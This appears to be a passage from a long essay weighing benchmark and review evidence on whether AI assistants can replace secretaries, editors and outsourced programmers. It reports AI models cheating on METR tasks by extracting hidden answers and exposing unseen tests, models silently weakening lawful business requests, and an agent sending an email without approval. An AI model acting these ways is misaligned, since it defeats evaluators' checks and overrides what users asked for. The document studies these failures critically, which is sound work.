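Early users are fairly happy with their assistants' memory. Jeremy Caplan, who writes a newsletter about useful software, tested 12 agents in October. *How I'm Using AI Agents* (Caplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots and a rival called Thine became much more useful with access to email, calendar, documents and meeting transcripts. They also kept track of what Caplan had promised people in meetings. Both keep one long conversation with the user, and both reliably recalled earlier parts of it. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes the single conversation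 as awkward, because it mixed work with personal tasks and the user couldn't search it. These anecdotes come from people who had used the products for days or weeks, so they can't show how well the memory works after a year.

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tests whether models can work out a person's habits from records. It uses a simulated computer filled with records from the life of Michael Scott, the office manager in the television comedy *The Office*, including 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food deliveries. Its 184 tasks are based on real requests from users of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. In one task, the model must work out what Michael usually tips on food deliveries, which no record states directly. Another model graded each attempt against three to 13 criteria, depending on the task.

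Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting every criterion on 55.4% of tasks. It succeeded on 66% of tasks in a single application but only 36% of those that needed seven or more. It did better at inferring habits (82% of 11 tasks) than at looking up single facts (54% of 13), though these samples are too small to prove much. Across all six models, about three-quarters of failures came from stopping too early or skipping an application that the task required. Less than 4% came from inventing facts about Michael.

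Newer models are much better at this kind of work. Aggarwal and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra scored over 90% on tasks that depend on a user's files and history, which suggests that finding and combining personal records is no longer the main obstacle. However, Jang and colleagues kept only tasks that a model could solve using only what was on the simulated computer, which makes the grading fair but excludes tasks that depend on something Anna mentioned only in conversation.

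### When to ask and when to guess

When the records don't help, the assistant should ask the manager if guessing would cause more trouble on average than asking. If there is a 20% chance of inviting the wrong Anna, and sorting that out would take half an hour, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so a question that takes the manager one minute is clearly worthwhile. If there is a 10% chance that the manager would have preferred another restaurant and would need five minutes to change it, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the assistant should just book.

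The arithmetic is simple, but the assistant has to estimate both numbers because the manager has stated neither. A model that assigns a high probability to the wrong Anna won't ask. It will also underestimate the damage if it has no information that the contract is about to end.

Researchers have begun to test directly whether assistants can do a secretary's work. Each session in *π-Bench* (2026) starts with an incomplete request from one of five kinds of user, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, and some requests depend on earlier sessions. Agents get one score for working out what the user wanted and another for completing the task. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes 216 meetings for an agent to arrange. In half of them, the participants have constraints that the agent learns only by asking.

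### Deciding what deserves an interruption

An assistant can act unprompted because its harness can start the loop at set times or when something happens, such as an email arriving. The model reads what has changed and then does nothing, acts, or alerts the manager.

It's hard to send only useful alerts when most messages don't need one. Suppose 100 emails arrive in a day and two need the manager's immediate attention. An assistant that catches both and wrongly flags 10% of the others will send about 12 alerts, ten of them needless. If it flags fewer emails, it may miss the train closure. Maes's 1994 programs decided when to act by their confidence alone, but the stakes matter too. A 30% chance that Anna can't get to lunch probably justifies an alert, but a newsletter the manager would almost certainly enjoy doesn't.

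Users have described some impressive catches. Dots found an appointment in a buried email and told Caplan that it was missing from the calendar. Thine reminded Caplan to send an important email. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, published in September, Meta's Muse found a message that the reviewer had missed, drafted a reply, revised it with the reviewer and sent it. However, reviewers may not know how often an assistant misses something, because they may never learn about the appointments it overlooks.

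An assistant that takes initiative can also create work for its user. In October, Schwartz (2026) complained in *I believe in AI. But my AI assistant gave me more work* of a to-do list that had its own to-do list. Desai (2026) reported in *My AI agent is making me lamer* an almost empty inbox and no missed messages, but spent the evenings asking the agent about discounts.

A test of this part of the job must let the system do nothing. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) uses daily logs from real people, extended with synthetic data, and one of its four parts tests whether a system can predict when help would be welcome. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that monitor something over a long period.

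### Dealing with people who want something else

Assistants can already handle some calls to strangers. In September the reporter Tan asked Muse to deal with a dental insurer. According to Tan's *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent* (2026), Muse phoned the company, gave Tan's member number, answered a security question, waited on hold and then connected Tan to a representative. But Muse didn't have to bargain with the insurer, as it might with Anna's office, which may want a different day, or with a shop, which wants a higher price.

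Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, tests whether an agent gets a good result for its user in calendar and shopping tasks. In the calendar tasks, the assistant has a score for how much its user likes each time slot, and the person requesting the meeting has the opposite preferences. In the shopping tasks, a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent over one product.

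"Outcome optimality" is the share of the available benefit that the agent gets for its user. If the buyer would pay at most B, the seller would accept at least S, and they agree on a price p, the buyer's agent scores (B − p) / (B − S). For example, if the buyer would pay up to £100 and the seller would accept as little as £60, a price of £95 scores 5/40, or about 0.13. A second score, for "due diligence", compares each of the agent's choices with what a simple, competent policy would have done, so that an agent gets less credit for a lucky first offer.

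All four models booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every sale. But the average meeting time was worse for the user than the midpoint, and most sales were close to the worst price the buyer would accept. GPT-4.1 hardly tried to bargain, and failed on both diligence and outcome in 95% of shopping tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained but still got poor results in roughly 90%. Explicit instructions to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in shopping, but its results still fell short. The models were better at calendars, where Gemini 3 Flash was both diligent and reasonably successful in 90% of tasks.

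A real secretary's job can be harder than Microsoft Research's test, which gave the assistant its user's preferences, because a manager may never write them down, as in the lunch example. But it is also easier because colleagues seldom want the exact opposite of what the manager wants. A secretary who won the best slot every time would also annoy people, and Microsoft Research acknowledges that pushing a senior executive too hard could damage the relationship, which its score doesn't measure.

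Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that training assistants to be agreeable and open makes them give up their user's position at the first resistance, and that they may also volunteer private information. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on six kinds of negotiation. When the model acted as a buyer, the share of its opening offers below its target price rose from 3% to 78%. A combined version had an average score of 0.627 across the six kinds, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613.

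The weakness therefore seems fairly easy to reduce with suitable training, at least in games that a program can score. However, practice at one game helped with others of similar structure, while practice at games with an unusual structure didn't help with other games. A general-purpose secretary would need to handle disputes unlike any of its training exercises.

### Keeping confidences

A secretary who arranges a meeting always reveals something about the manager's schedule. If the manager has a board meeting on Tuesday, a discreet secretary tells the other office only that the manager is busy that day, unless there is a reason to say why.

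*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested scheduling with groups of five AI assistants, each of which could see only its own user's calendar. In each of 90 tasks, the group had to arrange five three-person meetings while moving as few existing commitments as possible. Some calendar entries had sensitive labels, such as an appointment at an eating disorder clinic. The models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and the type of task, and none revealed a private label. That is encouraging, but their instructions restricted what they could share, and no assistant in the group was trying to extract secrets.

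The assistants revealed when their users were busy. To measure this, the researchers started from a 50% chance that each slot was taken, asked each assistant how its estimates of the others' calendars had changed, and counted the changes toward the truth. They also ran conventional scheduling programs for comparison. One, which sent the organiser a penalty score for using every slot, scheduled all the meetings. Another, set to protect privacy, revealed nothing measurable but scheduled fewer than half.

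Secrecy can also be unfair to other people. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little, partly because it mentioned how hard its user's commitments were to move only 6.3% of the time, against 29.2% for the other models. When some commitments were much harder to move than others, its games had the least even split of the inconvenience. If the manager's secretary won't say that Friday's review is easy to move, Anna may end up cancelling something more important.

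An assistant can also break a confidence by sending a message too early. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using an agent called Instinct to draft an email to a company's press officer. Instinct sent the email without approval while Bhatia was still deciding what to say. This caused no harm, and Bhatia then told Instinct always to ask first. Over the same month, Instinct also contacted airlines about missing points and collected insurance quotes, mostly with good results.

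### The cost of handing work over

Even a perfect assistant wouldn't be worth using for everything. Inverted Passion's *Why AI agents aren’t adopted widely* defines the value of delegating a task as the work avoided, minus the effort of noticing that the task could be delegated, briefing the assistant, supervising it and repairing mistakes, and minus the perceived risk.

If the manager could book the lunch in 12 minutes, delegating it might take one minute of discovery, two of briefing and three of checking. A 5% chance of a mistake that takes an hour to repair adds another three minutes on average. Delegating then saves three minutes, not counting any worry about the risk. If the manager also reads every message to Anna's office, the saving probably disappears. Good memory would shorten the briefing, and making the assistant responsible for all client lunches would spread the time spent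 on discovery and briefing over many bookings. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) describes setting up a dot for a small business and struggling at first to see what was new. After a few days, the difference seemed to be that the dot took on responsibilities instead of waiting for questions.

These difficulties existed long before AI. Gwern's essay *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* points out that many people can't make good use of a human assistant either. Companies that supply remote assistants sometimes make new clients fill in forms and take a short course first. Gwern therefore suggests that anyone who finds AI useless for a task should ask whether a person could do it for free, working only by email and with no memory of the client. If a person couldn't, a lack of machine intelligence can't be the explanation.

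Gwern wrote this when Claude 3.5 was current, and an assistant that can read a year of email and keep notes no longer starts each task without knowing the manager or remembering earlier work. The argument still applies to anything the manager has never put in writing. It also makes low use of assistants weak evidence that they are incapable. High use is weak evidence of competence too, since people may delegate only the tasks that are easy to explain and check.

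### What would settle it

Assistants in late 2026 can very probably do most of the individual steps in booking the lunch. Whether they can take over the whole job is much less clear, because most of the evidence comes from short simulated tasks, older models and enthusiastic reviewers. Microsoft Research and Zou et al. also compared their models with ideal choices or simple programs rather than with working secretaries, who would fall short of the ideal too.

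A convincing trial would give AI assistants and experienced human secretaries the same access to the affairs of similar managers for at least six months. Researchers would count corrected bookings, missed appointments, needless interruptions and broken confidences, and the minutes each manager spent briefing and checking. They would also ask the other parties, such as Anna's office, how the arrangements had gone. The assistant would be doing the whole job if its managers got equally good results for no more effort, but only part of it if they got good results only by supplying the missing facts themselves.

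Serious mistakes are rare enough that the trial would have to be fairly large. If n independent bookings produce no serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 200 would therefore take 600 bookings without a serious mistake. Twenty managers making ten bookings each a week would reach 600 in three weeks, but the trial would still have to run for months to test the assistant's memory.

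## Whether an assistant can be trusted to edit documents

An editor needs fewer unwritten facts than a secretary, because the document and the request contain most of what matters. The harder part of editing is handling what the request leaves out. Suppose the manager asks the assistant only to correct the report's growth figure from 13% to 4%. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026), a test of AI editors, sorts a document's sentences into three groups for this kind of edit. Some state the figure and need the new number. Others depend on the figure without repeating it, such as a remark about "another strong year", and need new wording. The rest, including a clumsy phrase that the lawyers insisted on, should stay exactly as they are.

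The editor also has to keep the author's meaning and voice in the sentences it changes, and tell the author what it changed. A polished new paragraph can fail at all of this, and the polish makes the failures easier to miss.

### Making an edit and undoing it

It is hard to measure how much an assistant damages a document, because somebody usually has to write a correct version for comparison. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft (2026), avoids this by having models make an edit and then reverse it. In one example, the model splits a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If both steps go perfectly, the content is the same as at the start, so any difference in content counts as damage.

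The researchers wrote a separate program for each type of document to score how similar the result is to the original. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, from Python code and crystallography to recipes and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and some related documents that the model doesn't need. Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with each trip starting from the result of the last. These are the average scores of the three best models and one older one:

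| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 models was about 50%. The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scored at least 98% at the end. Python was the only domain where most models met this standard, and Gemini met it in 11 of the 52 domains.

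Scores fell more on longer documents. In a separate test on five domains, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on 1,000-token documents after 20 interactions but only 59.9% on 10,000-token ones. The gap was seven points after two interactions, so a short trial would have shown little of the eventual difference. Removing the unneeded documents raised GPT-5.4's final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

When four models had tools to read and write files and run code, their final scores fell by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 lost only about three points each, while the two older models lost eight or nine.

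### A few large errors

If the 25% loss were spread evenly over the 20 interactions, each would lose about 1.4% of the remaining content (0.986^20 ≈ 0.75). A manager might reasonably accept this, expecting that a quick read could repair the small damage from each edit.

Models kept documents almost intact through many round trips, then lost ten points or more in a single trip. These critical failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the three best models' losses. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs, 50% of Opus's and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one.

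A short trial is a poor guide to an assistant's reliability. Only about 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, but more than half had one by the tenth. Most managers who tried it once would therefore have seen nothing alarming.

Assuming an even rate of loss also underestimates how much content survives longer work. At its average rate over 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 would have kept about 19% of the content after 100, but it kept just under 60% when the test was extended that far. One likely reason is that the longer test repeated the same few edits, which does less harm than varying them. GPT-5.4 finished with about 87% of the content when a single edit was repeated for all ten round trips, compared with 67% when the edits varied.

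Better models also make errors that are harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models mostly kept each item but got something in it wrong. An author is probably less likely to notice one altered amount than the loss of half a ledger. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.2, reorganising a whole document tended to do more damage than local changes to wording, and prose was damaged more than repetitive, structured text, though both effects were small.

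### What the round trip leaves out

The researchers acknowledge several limits of their design. One can't tell from the final score whether an error came from the edit or its reversal. A model can also score well by making a poor edit that is easy to undo. In a sample of steps, an AI judge found that models had carried out about 94% at least partly, but 17% only partly, so some scores may be too generous. The method also can't include requests with many good answers, such as "improve the style", which are a large part of an editor's work.

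In other ways the test is harsher than office work. Someone who wanted the unsplit ledger back would open the saved original instead of asking an assistant to rebuild it from the pieces. The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a clerk would do better over 20 such tasks. The tools were basic, and the models often used them to write out whole files again. The result might have been different with a harness that lets a model replace one sentence without touching the rest of the file.

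Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification the researchers published in May 2026, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool. It measures how well content is preserved when people check little between steps, not task success or user satisfaction. The researchers added that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, but they gave no figures for how much these help.

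The 25% figure is probably too high for the assistants of December 2026. The score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions were only 16 months apart. The pattern of rare, large errors may last longer, because the better models in the study had fewer critical failures but were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

### Changes that nobody asked for

A more capable model isn't necessarily more restrained. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tests this with faulty code, measuring how far each repair goes beyond what the fault required. It reports that GPT-5.5, on its high setting, solved 82% of the tasks at the first attempt, yet its excess changes were over four times those of Claude Opus 4.7. Some capable models added extra checks or rearranged calculations while fixing the fault. Tests can show whether the altered program still works, but there are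 no such tests for prose, where a needless change may alter the meaning.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. By a numerical measure, the students' revisions changed the meaning of the essays slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

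One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned a tentative objection into a case for introducing the cars properly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research in which such light revisions also made the prose more formal and sharply reduced use of the first person.

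The experts' comments covered content as well as grammar, so the models may have received conflicting instructions. They were also far from the best models available. But newer and stronger models have a related fault. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. AlShikh then counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so:

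| Model | Requests silently altered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two from Claude | 5.8% |

The two Claude models did this most in legal work, at a rate of 70.8%, compared with 19.9% for the others. When AlShikh challenged 65 of their changes, they admitted to substituting their own judgement in about three-quarters of cases.

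These requests involved more drafting than revising, and people may disagree about what counts as weakening an instruction. Still, Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models available, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, and differences in training seem more likely. Some of the changes may have been sensible, since a careful lawyer might object to the same payment terms, but a good editor would put the objection in the margin and leave the text as the client wanted it.

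Tests that check only the finished work would miss some failures. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated tasks, takes tasks that a model could otherwise solve and adds instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the model passed every check on its result and final response but broke one of those instructions.

### Changes that ought to follow

An assistant can also change too little. Kruthof tested this with 122 edits to synthetic research papers. Each edit required updates to about 16 other sentences. In one paper, the size of a collection falls from 215 documents to 80, so the phrase "medium-scale" and a description of the collection as "neither tiny nor sprawling" also have to change.

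Models rarely failed when a sentence repeated the number or used a standard label for it. In the 461 hardest cases, where the wording was less direct, five AI editors made between 14.8% and 70.5% of the necessary updates. A Claude Opus model scored highest, but asking it to write a short plan before editing lowered its score to 55.5%.

Averaging over easy and hard sentences hides most of this weakness. On a mixed set, a find-and-replace program made 75% of the updates and GPT-5-mini made 90%, but find-and-replace made none of the hard ones. Kruthof used artificial papers to know exactly which sentences depended on which facts, but an automated check found similar claims in 74 of 199 recent real papers about language technology.

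In the manager's report, an assistant would almost certainly replace 13% with 4%. But it might leave unchanged a later paragraph that recommends new offices because of rapid growth.

### How experts rate the results

The best-known comparison with professional editors is part of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations. According to *GDPval* (2025), its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. A grader from the same field sees the task and two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a human expert, and ranks them, as Epoch AI explains. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists editors among the occupations in which the models of 2025 could match or outdo people on much of the work. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons across all occupations, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic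 value” benchmarks tell us?*

This is good evidence that models can produce work that experts like. It is weaker evidence about editing, because each occupation has only 30 tasks. The format of the work also seems to matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the result was a PDF but only 14% when it was plain text, where attractive layout can't help.

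Brand and Burnham also point out that each task supplies the necessary information and allows no questions or later corrections. They found little information about how the graders made their comparisons. A grader could easily prefer the smoother of two reports without noticing that it had lost a hedge.

### Limiting the damage

With targeted edits, the model specifies a passage and its replacement, and the harness changes only that passage, so the rest of the document stays intact. However, *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* notes that the same passage may occur in several places. If a report uses "rose by 13%" for both sales and staff costs, a harness that doesn't check for duplicates could correct the wrong one. The harness can avoid this by rejecting the edit until the model supplies enough surrounding text to identify a single place.

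Targeted edits help less when the assistant has to reorganise a whole document, but a program can check what should have stayed the same. For example, a ledger that has been split and merged should have the same number of entries and the same total as before. Starting each new task from the last version the author approved also prevents errors from building up unnoticed.

Tracked changes expose silent alterations. The harness can compare the old and new files and mark every difference, so the author doesn't have to trust the model's summary. But this works poorly if the assistant edits too much. At ten seconds per change, an author can review ten requested changes in less than two minutes. Fifty needless changes bring the total to ten minutes and make a harmful one harder to spot.

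Tracked changes also don't mark sentences that the assistant should have changed but didn't, so the manager still has to read the unmarked paragraphs about growth, or ask someone else to.

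## Whether an assistant can replace an outsourced programmer

AI companies sold agents to programmers first in large part because repaired code is easier to check than edited prose. A manager can run a repaired script and look at the total, while an author has to read a revised report to find out whether the editor damaged it. A program is also text, so a language model can read the old version and write the new one without operating a graphical interface. Tests, small programs that compare the results with known answers, often run in seconds. Programmers also tend to keep every earlier version of their files, so a bad change is easy to undo.

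An outsourced programmer does more than write code that passes tests. The programmer also has to work out what the client wants. If a script counts December's sales twice, the fault could be in the script or in duplicate rows in the sales table, and the client may or may not want last year's charts redrawn. The programmer also has to learn the project's existing code, which other people wrote and where a second script may rely on the inflated total.

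The repair should also be maintainable, meaning the next programmer can understand and change it. Subtracting December's sales once at the end would correct the total only until somebody cleaned up the table. If the charts are wrong again in March, the client expects the contractor to take responsibility. Researchers have measured coding much more thoroughly than any of these other duties.

### METR's time horizon

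METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a software task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To find the human times, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could. One task, described in the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

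An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In slightly simpler notation than that of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for recent models imply a β of roughly 0.8. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 53 minutes.

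The name is a little misleading, because a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours or that anyone would leave it alone that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR warns that its tasks come with full instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company. The human completion times therefore resemble those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. An experienced employee might be much quicker, but these times are the right comparison for an outsourced programmer.

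METR's other warnings matter more here. The tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and agents did worse on the messier ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Its later analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR now labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR insists that its warnings about noise should be taken literally.

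The trend in the horizon is clearer than any single estimate of it. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every 131 days counting only models since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. At the faster rate, the best models a year later would reach about 34 hours, but METR's set has no tasks longer than 30 hours to test this.

### A constant rate of failure

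A client usually wants better odds than one in two. Toby Ord offered a simple way to work out what a 50% horizon implies about higher standards. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

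P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the earlier formula for a chain of steps, p to the power n, with the steps made very small. If h is five hours, the agent succeeds at half of five-hour tasks and a quarter of ten-hour ones. The task length for any other success rate q is h times ln(q)/ln(0.5), which is about 1.6 hours for 80% and about four minutes for 99%.

The formula also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily complete a two-day job. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days.

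Ord's formula can be compared with the 80% horizons from METR's own curve, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon by METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
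| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

Ord's formula is too optimistic for all six models, usually by a factor of about two. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 5 to 61 hours), but noise alone is unlikely to explain errors that all go in the same direction.

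Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower, lengthening the 50% horizon and shortening the 80% one. When METR recalculated the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. For a 50% horizon of nine hours, Ord's formula would give an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is closer but still too long.

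Hamilton (2026) found a better explanation by adding one number, k, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's original. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton fitted the formula to METR's data and got a k below 1 for every model.

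In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the correction and put the typical value of k for AI agents at about 0.6. With a five-hour half-life, that value gives an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes, close to METR's figure of 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. But the 99% horizon falls from four minutes to about 16 seconds.

The 16-second estimate is too uncertain to plan around. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's and, according to Ord, predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. So a client can't yet look up how large a job an assistant will get right 99 times in 100.

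### Slips and tasks that are too hard

People's k was even lower, at about 0.37. Hamilton takes this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas models keep making random errors. It could also be a statistical effect, because Ord had pointed out that mixing people of different abilities, or tasks of different difficulty, makes the failure rate seem to fall over time even if it is constant for each person on each task.

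There is fairly good evidence that the mix of tasks matters. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

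These results fit better with another reading of METR's curve. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of how hard it is, somewhat like a chess opponent's rating, whereas Ord's reading is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

A client deciding whether to rerun a failed job needs to know whether failures are random or concentrated in certain jobs. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, and tests reveal which attempts worked, a second try raises the chance to 75%. But if a third of jobs always succeed, a third never do, and the rest succeed half the time, a second try raises the chance from 50% to only 58%. The jobs that never succeed need a better model or a human programmer. But a client who sends the assistant similar repairs every month will soon know which ones it can do.

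A client with an unfamiliar job has no such record. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* contrasts an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR computes, with an 80% chance on a task picked at random. Very hard tasks lower the chance of success on a random task, so a new client can probably expect 80% success only on tasks shorter than METR's 80% horizon.

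### Passing the tests without doing the job

METR's latest attempt at a measurement, from June 2026, didn't produce a usable number. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see.

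Under METR's usual rule, which counts attempts where the model cheated as failures, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. According to Metavert, METR still had no firm figure for any newer model by early October.

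More than one model had this problem. In a separate METR report that Metavert summarises, reviewers looked at runs that the scoring program had passed on tasks longer than eight hours. They judged at least 16% of these runs illegitimate.

Coding suits AI agents mainly because programs can be tested, but cheating makes tests less useful as a check. If the only test of the manager's script is that last year's total comes to £4.1 million, a model can pass by writing that number into the script. The chart will then be wrong once the next year's sales are added. A careful client would keep some tests hidden from the assistant and have somebody read the code.

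Code can also pass its tests without cheating and still be unwanted. SWE-bench Verified, probably the best-known coding benchmark, gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Models now score near the maximum. A discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives that model's score as 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier.

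However, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, the people who look after such projects, rejected half of the repairs that had passed the tests. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the project's conventions. If maintainers rejected the same share of Mythos Preview's passing repairs, they would accept about 47% of its attempts, although a better model may also write tidier code. The rejections are direct evidence about maintainability, which passing a test doesn't show. They are also consistent with METR's finding that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

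### The Remote Labor Index

Clients who hire freelancers judge the finished work, so a benchmark built from commissioned projects should better test whether an assistant can replace an outsourced programmer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's result. The median completion time was 11.5 hours. The median cost was $200 and the average was $633.

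Three human evaluators compared each AI result with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. When the researchers released the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

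Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has released newer versions of Fable since then, so the best current score is probably higher.

Some of the improvement came from giving the agents more time, money and software. In 2025 an AI result cost an average of $2.34 to produce, and some agents had a limit of one hour. In 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each result until it approved it or the money ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, which the researchers chose so that most projects would finish below it. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional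 charged.

The index provides rather little evidence about programming, because most of its projects involve other work, such as animation, architecture, product design or music. Mazeika and colleagues left out desktop applications and back-end development, the part of a system that users never see, because evaluators had to be able to view the results in a web browser. They might well have excluded the manager's script. Agents did fairly well on the projects that involved code, such as interactive charts, even in 2025.

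### Why the two scores differ

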